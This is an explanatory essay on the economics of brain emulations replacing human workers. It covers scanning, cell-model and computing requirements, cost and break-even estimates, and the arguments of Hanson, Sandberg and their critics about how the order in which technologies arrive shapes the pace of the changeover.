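# How fast emulated workers would replace human labor: from the first costly brain emulations to an economy they dominate

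## What is an emulated worker, and when would the changeover begin and end?

An emulated worker is a brain emulation that does paid work. A brain emulation is a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. An emulation would have that person's memories, skills and habits, and it could do a job through a screen, a voice or a robot body.

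The earliest emulations would probably cost much more to run than a person earns. Computing has grown cheaper for decades, and if that trend held, running costs would eventually fall below wages, first in the best-paid professions and later in ordinary ones. Since the 1990s, a small group of economists and philosophers has argued about whether it would then take decades, years or months for emulations to do most paid work.

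Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has written most of the economic work on the question. His *If Uploads Come First* (1994) compares building an emulation to porting software. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new kind of machine without understanding how the program works. Similarly, the builders of an emulation would need to know how small units of the brain respond to their inputs and how those units connect in one person's head, but they would not need a theory of thought. Hanson concluded that emulations might arrive before anyone could write a human-level intelligence from scratch, but recent progress in AI has made that view much harder to hold.

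*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, and calls a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. An employer would notice the difference on the first unfamiliar task. By this test, a project Stanford University announced in November 2026 would produce a simulation, although its founders speak of a "digital twin" of the human brain. The team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital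 twin of human* (2026). Such imaging cannot resolve single neurons, and the model would not be a copy of any one person.

### Scanning, cell models and computers

An emulation requires three technologies: a way to scan a brain in enough detail, models of how each type of brain cell behaves, and computers able to run the whole emulation. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a forecasting model around these requirements in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). He added a fourth condition, a project with enough money to buy the computers.

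Today's most detailed scanning method destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into extremely thin layers and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every cell from layer to layer, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). The largest complete connectome, of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, appeared in September 2026. *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026), from Britain's public research funder UKRI, reports that seven microscopes ran for a year to record 124 million synaptic connections. The map covers 166,700 neurons, and MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that it took 44 years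 of human labor.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many. The largest piece anyone has scanned at this resolution is a cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping has fallen from $16,500 per neuron for the original roundworm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, though that one-time expense could be spread over any number of copies.

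Models of the cells are necessary because a wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength, the delay of the signal or the electrical properties of the cells. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explained this in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), after a wave of internet stunts with the new fly map, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

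*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a female fly's wiring can do without those details. The researchers treated all 172,433 neurons as simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, took the settings from an earlier published model, and connected the network to a simulated body. The virtual fly found its way around obstacles to 95% of the odor sources in nine arenas. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number each neuron had, it reached only 18%, so the measured wiring accounts for much of the behavior. But when they tested 15 pathways with known roles in the living fly, only seven met the criteria they had set in advance. In one escape pathway, the signal didn't reach the muscles because the pathway relies on an electrical junction that the map lacks.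 An odor also activated 68% of the cells in a memory center where 5 to 10% respond in a real fly. Rescaling just one class of synapse brought that figure close to the natural range.

Lifelike movement on its own is poor evidence that a model is right. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) attached a roundworm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The hybrid walked like a real fly, though it corresponds to no animal. Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving their network untrained and comparing it with the shuffled version. An emulated accountant would need checks at least as strict, and nobody yet knows which biological details the model must include. Candidates include hormones and the brain's supporting cells. Hanson expected that an emulation that was nearly right but wrong in some detail, such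 as the hormonal control of emotion, would probably go mad.

Computers are the most advanced of the three technologies. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a summary of a longer report, estimates that a human-scale model needs around 10 billion billion operations per second and one to three million gigabytes of memory. Memory and the connections between chips now limit such models more than raw speed does. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex, would fit on the German supercomputer JUPITER. The largest actual runs used 1,024 graphics chips and about 230 million neurons. The connections were random, so even the full-size network would resemble a cortex only in size.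 Speed is also a difficulty. A more realistic model of part of a monkey's cortex, with four million neurons on 32 older chips, needed about 15 seconds of computing for each second of brain activity.

Researchers can simulate large networks and map small brains, but they cannot yet do both for the same large brain. Even for the roundworm, a leading model of brain and body includes only 136 of the animal's 302 neurons, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026). The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo helped simulate an entire mouse cortex of almost ten million neurons on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation's wiring cannot have been a copy of any one mouse's, because the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain at the time was one cubic millimeter.

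*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, says a coarse model of the whole mouse brain is feasible within five years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that simulating a human brain is a few decades away.

### Why economists treat emulations differently from other machines

Most machines take over some tasks and leave others to people. A spreadsheet does the sums, for example, and the accountant spends more time advising clients. Hanson argues that emulations would break this pattern because they resemble humans so closely. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he reasoned that when two kinds of worker differ a lot, each can keep the jobs it does better. An emulation has a person's whole range of abilities. If it outperforms people in one job, or does the same work for less, it can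 probably do so in nearly all of them, which leaves displaced workers few other jobs to take.

Emulations would also need no upbringing. A human worker takes about two decades to raise and educate, so the supply of human labor responds very slowly to demand. A copy of a trained emulation could start work at once. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build the hardware to run them, if somebody paid for it.

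Copying an emulation also preserves its training. Hanson's example was a contract lawyer who agrees to let others copy her. Every copy knows contract law from the start and can earn a lawyer's fee. If she is willing to keep making copies as fees fall, a large share of all contract lawyers might end up being copies of her. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a manager who trains one emulation for a job and then copies it a million times. Training becomes a fixed cost, like writing a program, and the training cost per worker falls with every copy.

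These advantages would not all apply from the start. Hanson thought that without good bodies, early emulations would be limited to work such as writing or mathematics, and that they would still have to learn the particulars of each workplace from colleagues. But hardware, money and permission, rather than births and schooling, would limit the supply of labor, so a change in who does the world's work might happen much faster than the generations it would normally take.

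### Four dates

The measured length of the takeover depends on which events mark its start and end. The table defines four possible markers and places them in an invented example. In the example, the first emulation costs $12.8 million a year to run, and that cost halves every two years. The best-paid profession earns just over $400,000 a year, and the median worker earns $50,000. Emulations collect most of the world's pay three years after their running cost falls to the median wage.

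| Date | What has happened by then | Year | Yearly running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working emulation | An emulation is sane and able to work, whatever it costs to run | 0 | $12.8 million |
| First profitable emulation | An emulation costs less to run than people in some profession earn | 10 | $400,000 |
| Median break-even | An emulation costs no more to run than the median human worker earns | 16 | $50,000 |
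| Dominance | More than half of all pay for work goes to work done by emulations | 19 | about $18,000 |

Running cost is the total yearly cost of hardware rental, power, cooling and upkeep for one working emulation. The changeover is the period from the first profitable emulation to dominance, which takes nine years in this example. The period would be 19 years if measured from the first working emulation, and three if measured from median break-even. Hanson told his MIT interviewer that the change, once it appears, "could happen within just five years", but he did not say which of these dates he was counting from.

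The gap between the first two dates could be very wide, or there could be none. Sandberg assumed that an emulation would compete with a human once it cost about $1 million, but his model allowed a project to spend up to $1 billion on computing for the first one. If computers were already cheap when an emulation first worked, it would be profitable immediately. In 1994, Hanson used a different marker, the day when serious money starts to flow into making emulations, which he called the "dawn". It is closest to the date of the first profitable emulation, though investors who expected profits might move sooner.

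The end of the changeover is defined by emulated workers' share of total pay. Counting workers instead would give an earlier date. Hanson expects emulated workers' wages to fall almost to their running cost. If they earned $10,000 each and humans earned $50,000, there would have to be five emulated workers for every human before the two groups earned the same total. By headcount, the changeover would have ended when there was one emulated worker for every human.

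### What sets the pace, and who disagrees

Four processes determine how much time passes between these dates. Better software and cheaper chips lower the cost of running emulations, which determines how many professions they can enter at a profit. The supply of hardware limits the number of emulations, because each one needs computing equipment that somebody has to finance, build and power. Adoption takes time because employers have to reorganize their work and governments have to allow emulations to do it. Finally, emulated engineers might speed up the research that makes emulations cheaper and better.

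Hanson has degrees in physics and philosophy, a doctorate in social science, and nine years' experience as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. His account is mainly about markets, in which many firms compete, prices fall, and emulations spread through the economy as earlier technologies did, only faster. Two critics disputed it in November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog Hanson wrote for at the time. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, argued that the first group with working emulations could use copies of its best scientists to improve the technology and so pull ahead of its competitors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, doubted more generally that past economic growth is any guide to a world in which minds can redesign themselves. Hanson replied that improvements would come from many places and leak between firms, so no single group would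 get far ahead.

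## When would an emulation cost less than a human worker?

Estimating when an emulation would first be profitable requires knowing how much computing it uses, what that computing costs per year, and how many hours of work it yields. Economists can calculate a machine's yearly cost from its price, but neuroscientists do not yet know how much computing an emulation needs. Their estimates differ so widely that this number adds more uncertainty to the date than the others do.

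### How much computing one emulation needs

Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom held a workshop on brain emulation in Oxford in 2007. Their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), lists eleven possible levels of detail for modeling a brain. The table shows six of them, for a human brain running at normal speed. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers.

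| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Every neuron and connection, as simple units that fire | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| The electrical state of small segments of each cell | 10²² | 10,000 |
| The same, plus the cell's small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| The same, plus its proteins | 10²⁶ | 10 million |
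| Every single molecule | 10⁴³ | 310 trillion |

A more detailed emulation has more parts to track and often has to update them more frequently. The electrical model divides the brain's cells into 10¹⁵ segments, called compartments, and recalculates each one 10,000 times a second. Each recalculation takes 1,000 operations, for a total of 10²² operations a second. A model of single molecules would have to track 10²⁵ of them and update each one 10¹⁵ times a second.

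Nobody knows which row is detailed enough. The consensus at the workshop was roughly the electrical model, and Sandberg later centered his forecasts there. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the requirement "radically uncertain". They worked through an intermediate case in which each neuron has five compartments and each synapse grows briefly stronger or weaker with use. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an essay by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, uses their data to estimate that this model needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 98% of them for synapses.

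That is about 700 times less than the roadmap's figure for electrical detail. The roadmap's model runs a full electrical calculation in all 10¹⁵ compartments. The newer model runs one in only 430 billion, and handles the brain's 170 trillion synapses with a formula that takes much less computation. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a highly detailed model could need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

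Carlsmith (2020) gives a much lower number in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain*. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. His estimate allows for any program that can do this, but an emulation has to reproduce a particular person's brain, including any inefficiencies. His figure is therefore closer to a hope for what compression might achieve than to an estimate for the first working emulation.

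Carlsmith priced a V100, a common data-center chip at the time, at about $10,000 for 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that price, enough chips for 10¹⁵ operations per second cost $100,000, enough for 10¹⁸ cost $100 million, and enough for 10²² cost $1 trillion. If prices halve every two years, each tenfold increase in the computing required delays break-even by six to seven years, so the electrical model would break even about 27 years after the simple firing model.

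The roadmap also estimated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power for each level. For the simple firing model, that year was 2019 if the trend in supercomputer prices continued, or 2042 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. The 2019 estimate was too early, since $1 million at Carlsmith's price in 2020 bought only 10¹⁶ operations per second, a hundredth of what the model requires.

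### What an hour would cost on today's chips

Cortical neurons fire only a few times a second, but the standard method recalculates every synapse 10,000 times a second, whether or not a signal has arrived. djbinder assumes a program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, which cuts the work to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect this method to greatly reduce computation, but they note that it helps less in dense, busy networks and that few simulators support it. Counting operations can also mislead, because a chip has to store the brain it is simulating.

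A synapse takes up memory even when it is silent. The version of the model that Zanichelli and colleagues made estimates for has no long-term learning, so it could not form new memories. Most jobs require forming new memories, and adding long-term learning roughly doubles the data stored for each synapse. The total in djbinder's essay comes to about 3.5 million gigabytes. The essay measures hardware in Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, so one emulation would fill about 44,000 of them.

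The essay's central estimate is lower, at 20,000 chips. That many chips hold less than half of the data, so the estimate depends on further savings, such as discarding the weakest synapses, which nobody has validated in a detailed brain model. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendix containing this arithmetic, and djbinder describes the estimates as rough. At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior knowledge worker.

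In practice, researchers are still further away. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips in 2024. The neurons were heavily simplified, and djbinder puts the speed at about 1/120 of real time. Even running day and night, an emulated worker at that speed would take almost 25 years to do what a person does in one working year.

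### Why a machine that keeps getting cheaper costs so much to use

The $2 that a cloud company charges has to cover its electricity, the interest on the money it spent, and the value its chips lose as better ones appear. The last item is usually the largest. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), derived the amount that a machine must earn in order to be worth buying:

yearly rental = price × (interest rate + yearly rate of price decline)

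Suppose a machine able to run one emulation costs $1 million, the interest rate is 10%, and the machine's price halves every two years. An investor who puts the $1 million in the bank for a year can then buy the same machine for $707,000, saving $293,000 on the price and earning $100,000 in interest. Buying the machine now makes sense only if it would earn at least about $393,000 in that year. If it would earn less, as Hanson put it, "investors would rather wait till prices fall further."

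The formula gives the rental rate at a single moment. Halving every two years is a continuous decline of 34.7% a year, so on the day of purchase the machine must earn at a rate of 44.7% of $1 million, or $447,000 a year. A year later, the machine is worth less, so the required rate has fallen to $316,000 a year.

If prices were steady, the same machine would have to earn only $100,000 a year. Falling prices therefore make emulations cheap sooner, but they also raise the amount a machine must earn each year to be worth buying now. In this example, an investor who ignored the falling price would buy more than four years too early. In Hanson's model, investors start making machine workers only when wages reach the required rental, because until then they earn more by waiting.

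The model assumes that machines never wear out. If a tenth of them failed each year, the rental would rise by another $100,000. It would rise by the same amount if investors demanded a 20% return instead of 10% to back an untried kind of worker.

### Is a $1 million emulation competitive?

Sandberg gave no calculation to support his remark that a $1 million emulation could compete with a human, but we can check it with the rental formula.

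A machine can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 1,800. If the emulation works all of those hours, $447,000 buys almost five human working years at about $92,000 each, which is less than many professionals earn.

Electricity can cost more than renting the hardware. A machine that draws one megawatt, including cooling, uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $700,000 at 8 cents each. Hardware and electricity together then cost $1.15 million a year, or $236,000 for every 1,800 hours worked. The table compares these cases with djbinder's estimate for present-day chips. Its fourth row assumes that the emulation works only half the time.

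| Case | Yearly running cost | Hours worked | Cost per 1,800 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million machine, steady prices, no power bill | $100,000 | 8,760 | $21,000 |
| Prices halve every two years | $447,000 | 8,760 | $92,000 |
| The same, drawing one megawatt | $1.15 million | 8,760 | $236,000 |
| The same, working 12 hours a day | $1.15 million | 4,380 | $472,000 |
| 20,000 H100 chips at $2 an hour | $350 million | 8,760 | $72 million |

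Sandberg's remark holds for well-paid work. An emulated surgeon or senior lawyer might well be worth running at $236,000. If Sandberg's $1 million is instead the full yearly cost, the emulation costs $205,000 per human working year, and the conclusion is much the same.

The remark is too optimistic for the median worker. To match someone who earns $50,000 for 1,800 hours of work, a machine that runs nonstop could cost at most about $243,000 a year. Even with free electricity, the hardware could cost no more than about $545,000. If the machine draws a megawatt, the electricity alone costs $144,000 for every 1,800 hours, so it would cost more than the worker even if the hardware were free. It would have to draw less than 350 kilowatts before cheaper hardware could bring its cost down to the median worker's.

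One megawatt is an assumption, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. In most of Sandberg's simulated futures, the first emulation needs much more energy than a human brain, and in some it needs more than the world's electricity supply. He concluded that energy could constrain early emulations, particularly if computers were the last of the required technologies to arrive. Hanson expects emulations on mature, very efficient hardware to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting the hardware.

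On present-day chips, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, 200 times as much as djbinder's senior knowledge worker. If that cost halved every two years and there were no other obstacles, it would reach the senior worker's $200 an hour in about 15 years and the median worker's pay in about 21. If an emulation needed 40,000 chips instead of 20,000, both dates would be two years later. If faithful emulation required the electrical detail described in the 2008 roadmap, they could be decades later.

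### Speed-adjusted wages

The emulation considered so far thinks at human speed. A faster one does more work in an hour and should earn more. Its speed-adjusted wage is what a human would be paid for the work it does in an hour. An emulation running at five times human speed in a $200-an-hour job has a speed-adjusted wage of $1,000 an hour. At a tenth of human speed, its speed-adjusted wage would be $20 an hour.

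Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. If so, cost and earnings rise together, and an emulation breaks even on the same date whatever its speed. Sandberg makes a similar assumption and points out that developers who accept a slow emulation could have one running sooner.

If memory is the limit, cost does not rise in proportion to speed. The 20,000 chips in djbinder's essay are needed to hold the brain's data, and they could run it at up to about five times human speed for the same $40,000 an hour. At that top speed, each human-equivalent hour of work would cost $8,000, which would bring break-even forward by between four and five years at the assumed rate of price decline. Slowing the emulation down would save little, because the chips would still have to hold the whole brain.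 Speeds of ten times or more seem unachievable with this number of chips. The model advances in steps of a ten-thousandth of a second, and all the chips must finish one step and exchange signals before any can start the next.

Employers might not pay the full speed-adjusted wage at first. Hanson noted in 1994 that the first emulations would have mostly human colleagues and would manage processes built for human reaction times. A fast emulation could read manuals quickly but would spend much of its expensive time waiting for other people. Work done alone, such as proving theorems or writing a long program, would involve less waiting.

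### Which professions would come first

An emulation of a tax lawyer needs about the same hardware as an emulation of a receptionist, so it costs about the same to run, but it replaces a higher wage. Falling costs would therefore make emulations profitable in the best-paid professions first, then in lower-paid ones. At $236,000 per human working year, an emulation would cost less than a human worker in only a small minority of jobs. Once the cost has halved twice, to $59,000, it would cost less in a large share of professional jobs.

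Hourly pay, rather than annual salary, determines which workers would face competition from emulations first. An executive who earns $400,000 for 3,000 hours of work costs $133 an hour. A specialist who earns $300,000 for 1,800 hours costs $167 an hour, and so would face competition sooner.

This order would also depend on what equipment an emulation needs and who volunteers to be scanned. A surgeon earns more per hour than an actuary, but an emulated surgeon would need a robot with dexterous hands and a precise sense of touch, while an emulated actuary would need only a screen. The scan destroys the brain, and Hanson expects the first volunteers to be people at the peak of their careers. If no skilled member of a profession agreed to be scanned, emulations would have to learn the profession first.

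In Hanson's 1994 account, a lender pays for a copy's new brain and body, and the copy repays the loan from its wages. Some emulations would borrow to learn a new trade if the expected wages also covered the cost of training. Three months of training would cost about $287,000 at the running cost in the example. That is a lot for a single worker, but if 1,000 trained copies shared the cost, each would pay only about $287.

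### Rest, bodies and the price of the scan

The assumption of 8,760 working hours favors emulations more than any other in the calculation. An emulated person would presumably still tire and want time off, and its hardware would cost money during those hours. Hanson thinks emulations might work about 12 hours a day, which doubles the cost of each hour worked, as the table shows. He suggests that an employer could avoid paying for time off by copying a rested emulation at the start of the day, then ending or retiring the copy when its work was done. He estimates that this would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever the copy learned during the day would be lost.

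A virtual body and office would add very little to the cost. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that surroundings convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, and a detailed simulated body about a hundred trillion. Together that is less than a thousandth of the computing needed for even the simple firing model. A robot body would add more because it is a second machine to buy, power and repair, and the rental formula applies to it too. Robots may get cheaper more slowly than chips, which would give buyers less reason to wait. Several emulations could share one robot in shifts.

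None of these figures includes the cost of making the emulation. djbinder estimates that scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would cost about $100 billion. The alternative is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses. djbinder puts its cost at around $4 billion, assuming faster optics that nobody has yet combined with the method at this resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues show the cost of mapping falling toward $1 per neuron by 2030, which would still be $86 billion for a human brain. Maximilian Schons, a lead author of their report, has guessed that the whole project of building a first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, though that guess could easily be off by a factor of ten. Part of the expense is fitting the model to the scan and to recordings of living neurons, a step for which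 Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable cost estimates.

The more copies share the cost of a scan, the less it adds to the cost of each one. At 10% interest, a $4 billion scan costs $400 million a year. Spread over 1,000 copies, that is $400,000 each, which would raise the yearly cost of the one-megawatt emulation by about a third. Over 100,000 copies, it is $4,000 each. With a $100 billion scan, 1,000 copies would each have to earn an extra $10 million a year. An emulated surgeon could therefore cost less to run than a human surgeon earns and still be a bad investment if the market had room for only a few hundred copies. Investors who had to pay for the scan might instead wait a few more years for running costs to fall to the level of pay in a larger, lower-paid profession.

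## Does it matter which technology arrives last?

Emulations would go through an expensive early stage only if computers were the last of the three technologies to be ready. In the invented example with four dates, the first emulation cost $12.8 million a year to run, and prices took 16 years to fall to the median wage of $50,000. Suppose scientists needed 16 more years to finish their models of brain cells. Chips would still get cheaper in the meantime, because people buy them for other purposes. The first emulation would work in year 16 and cost $50,000 a year. The first working emulation, the first profitable emulation and median break-even would all come on the same date.

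This delay would remove the years in which people could watch expensive emulations get cheaper, without making dominance come any sooner. If dominance still came three years after median break-even, workers and governments would have three years to react to a working emulation instead of 19.

A hardware overhang is existing computing power that could run many emulations as soon as the first one works. It makes the first emulations cheap and lets their owners make many copies before anyone builds new machines.

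### Hanson's three cases

Hanson explained why the order matters in *Bad Emulation Advance*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, after IBM announced a large brain simulation in 2009. The simulation had a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, which IBM compared to a cat's brain, and it ran 100 times slower than real time. DARPA, the American military's research agency, was also spending at least $40 million on a chip that would mimic brains. Hanson thought the chip project was bad news because he wanted computers to be the last technology to arrive, and special hardware would make that less likely.

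If computers are the last technology to arrive, the first emulations are expensive, and emulations take over jobs slowly as their cost falls. Computing improves steadily, so people can predict roughly when each profession will be affected. Many competing firms make computers, so unequal access is less of a worry. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls this an "anticipated broad transition", meaning that people see it coming and many take part.

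If scanning were the last technology to arrive, people would probably see emulations coming, because scanning also improves gradually. But the scanning industry is small, and one large investment could speed it up unexpectedly. The first good scan would also be worth far more than the second, because its owners could make billions of copies. Hanson, who calls this case anticipated but narrow, warned that copies of the first few people might fill most of the economy's niches before anyone scanned the hundredth person. The first team might gain a lot of power unless it had made agreements with its rivals.

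Starting with only a few scanned people could also slow the changeover. Hanson expects emulations' wages to fall close to their running costs by the time about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs. But a company that owned the only emulated lawyer could limit the number of copies and charge only slightly less than human lawyers do, so law firms would save little by switching.

If cell models come last, the timing is hardest to predict, because the missing piece might be a sudden insight. Computers would already be cheap, and laboratories might have scans in storage. The team with the insight could quickly go from a model that doesn't work to thousands of emulated workers. Hanson expected this to cause the most disruption, including large inequalities in military power. He therefore recommended speeding up research on cell models, so they are ready before computers are cheap.

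In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one reader objected that a sudden insight would favor a small team working in secret, an outcome Hanson usually considered unlikely. Hanson apparently replied that power can be concentrated in several ways, and that most future people could be copies of one person without any single group ruling the world. This distinction is reasonable, since copies of the same lawyer could work for rival firms, but the first team would still have a large lead.

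### Sandberg's 100,000 simulated histories

Sandberg tried to put numbers on these cases with his 2014 model, which requires the three technologies and a project that can afford the computers. His program generated 100,000 possible histories. In each one, it drew random values for the following:

- **Level of detail.** The values center on detailed electrical models, with a typical spread of one level up or down the roadmap's list.
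- **Budget for computing.** This ranges from $1 million to $1 billion, and a budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.
- **Computer prices.** The program fits a curve to a random sample of past data. Progress eventually levels off, at a different height in each history.
- **Scanning.** Serious work starts at some point in the next 30 years and takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
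- **Neuroscience.** Work starts on the same date as scanning, but the standard deviation is 30 years, because Sandberg found this the hardest part to estimate.

The first emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Sandberg ran the model with two sets of historical computing data, one from Koh and Magee and one from the economist William Nordhaus. He also tried a version in which computing improves at a steady rate forever.

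| Computing trend | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last | No emulation ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee's data, leveling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% | 8% | 35% | 20% |
| Nordhaus's data, leveling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% | 17% | 51% | 51% |
| Steady improvement | 2115 | 2101–2129 | most | few | few | none |

The two data sets give different shares for the main obstacle mostly because the percentages leave out some histories. With Nordhaus's data, computers never become good enough in 51% of histories, and the shares in the middle columns exclude these. If we add them back as histories where hardware is the main obstacle, and assume the shares for Koh and Magee's data also leave out failures, hardware is the main obstacle in 67% of all histories with Nordhaus's data and 65% with Koh and Magee's. The data sets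 differ mainly in whether poor hardware delays emulations or prevents them. Only histories with emulations can have a changeover, and among those it remains unclear whether hardware or neuroscience is more likely to come last.

Sandberg wrote that readers should take his predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the inputs were largely his own guesses. His arrival dates are also twelve years old. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still repeats his estimate of a 50% chance by 2064, but mistakenly credits it to the 2008 roadmap instead of this model.

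The model probably underestimates how often scanning comes last. It includes a duration for scanning but no price, as Sandberg acknowledged, so none of its simulated histories include a delay before someone pays for a scan.

### How many emulations would $1 million buy?

Sandberg measured how much the order of arrival matters by what he called overshoot, the number of emulations that $1 million of computing can run when the first emulation works. He took $1 million as the rough price of a competitive emulation.

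If hardware comes last, overshoot is always between 0.001 and 1. The project buys a computer as soon as it can afford one, so the first emulation uses the whole budget. A $1 billion project therefore gets a thousandth of an emulation per $1 million. If prices halve every two years, the cost of an emulation then takes about 20 years to fall to $1 million. For a budget of $32 million, the midpoint of Sandberg's range on a logarithmic scale, it takes ten years.

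When scanning or neuroscience comes last, overshoot can be much higher. The most common results are below 1,000, but overshoot reaches several billion in the top quarter of results and 10¹⁶ in the top tenth, which is more than a million emulations for every living person. An overshoot of 1,000 would be enough to skip the expensive stage, because the hardware for one emulation would cost $1,000. By the rental formula, with 10% interest and prices halving every two years, the emulation would have to earn only about $450 a year plus the cost of electricity.

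The largest figures are hard to believe. They occur when the brain is unexpectedly simple and scientists discover this only after decades of progress in computing. Some also require physically impossible computers. In the top 5% of Sandberg's price curves, a dollar buys more than 3 × 10⁵² operations per second by 2100. One physical limit he cites is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, so a dollar would have to buy 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit. Sandberg said it was unclear how plausible the extreme cases were.

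The order also affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers can emulate smaller animals first, and anyone can estimate when computers will be powerful enough to emulate a human brain. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough might follow decades of apparent failure, after most people have stopped paying attention.

### Are earlier breakthroughs gentler?

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a popular argument that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would lead to human-level AI before 2060. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post summarizing their conference talk, Sandberg wrote that the argument depends on what holds AI back.

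If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing as its developers can afford, and they will have to wait for more hardware before they can run many copies. But if the obstacle is a missing idea, computers will keep improving after they are powerful enough, so developers can run many copies, or a few very fast ones, as soon as somebody has the idea. Hiring more researchers may not bring the idea much sooner, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten. He concluded that an early breakthrough would start gently and a late one would be sudden, and that it was hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth.

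Sandberg added that the same problem could affect emulations if neuroscience delayed them. Like Hanson, he suggested working harder on scanning and neuroscience now, so that the first emulation would arrive while computing was still scarce.

Part of his evidence about AI is out of date. He noted that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 but AI had not improved as much. Since he wrote, larger computers have made AI models much more capable. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, says that large language models now surpass humans at many cognitive tasks and that their predictions improve as developers scale up training. His argument is stronger for emulations, because extra chips do not supply missing measurements of living neurons.

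In Sandberg's 2014 model, emulations tend to arrive earlier when scanning or neuroscience comes last than when hardware does. Many of the early arrivals are therefore sudden and many of the late ones gentle, so the results do not support a simple rule that earlier is gentler. In the version with steady computing progress, half of the arrivals come after 2115, usually with little overshoot. Sandberg had found this late and smooth outcome hard to defend.

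The two results differ because the 2010 argument takes the amount of computing an emulation needs as given, while the 2014 model varies it. How suddenly emulations arrive depends on how long enough computing has been affordable before the other technologies are ready. Suppose a project could afford enough computing for a simple brain model in 2030. If the neuroscience is finished in 2060 rather than 2040, computers will have had 30 years to get cheaper instead of ten, so the breakthrough will be more sudden. But if a faithful emulation needs so much detail that no project can afford the hardware until 2075, it will arrive later still and start out expensive.

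### Which technology looks likely to come last?

The case for computers arriving last depends on how much detail an emulation needs. The roadmap's electrical model needs 10²² operations per second. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder's essay, puts an H100 chip's useful speed for brain simulation at 67 trillion operations per second, so the electrical model would take about 150 million chips. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $300 million an hour, or about $2.6 trillion a year. Even if the price halved every two years, the yearly cost would take about 23 years to fall to $1 billion.

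If the intermediate model from 2025 is detailed enough, computers would almost certainly not be the last technology to arrive. Renting djbinder's 20,000 chips for a year would fit within Sandberg's largest budget, and the world already has many times that number of AI chips. By this standard, the hardware for a first emulation already exists, although it is much too expensive for ordinary work.

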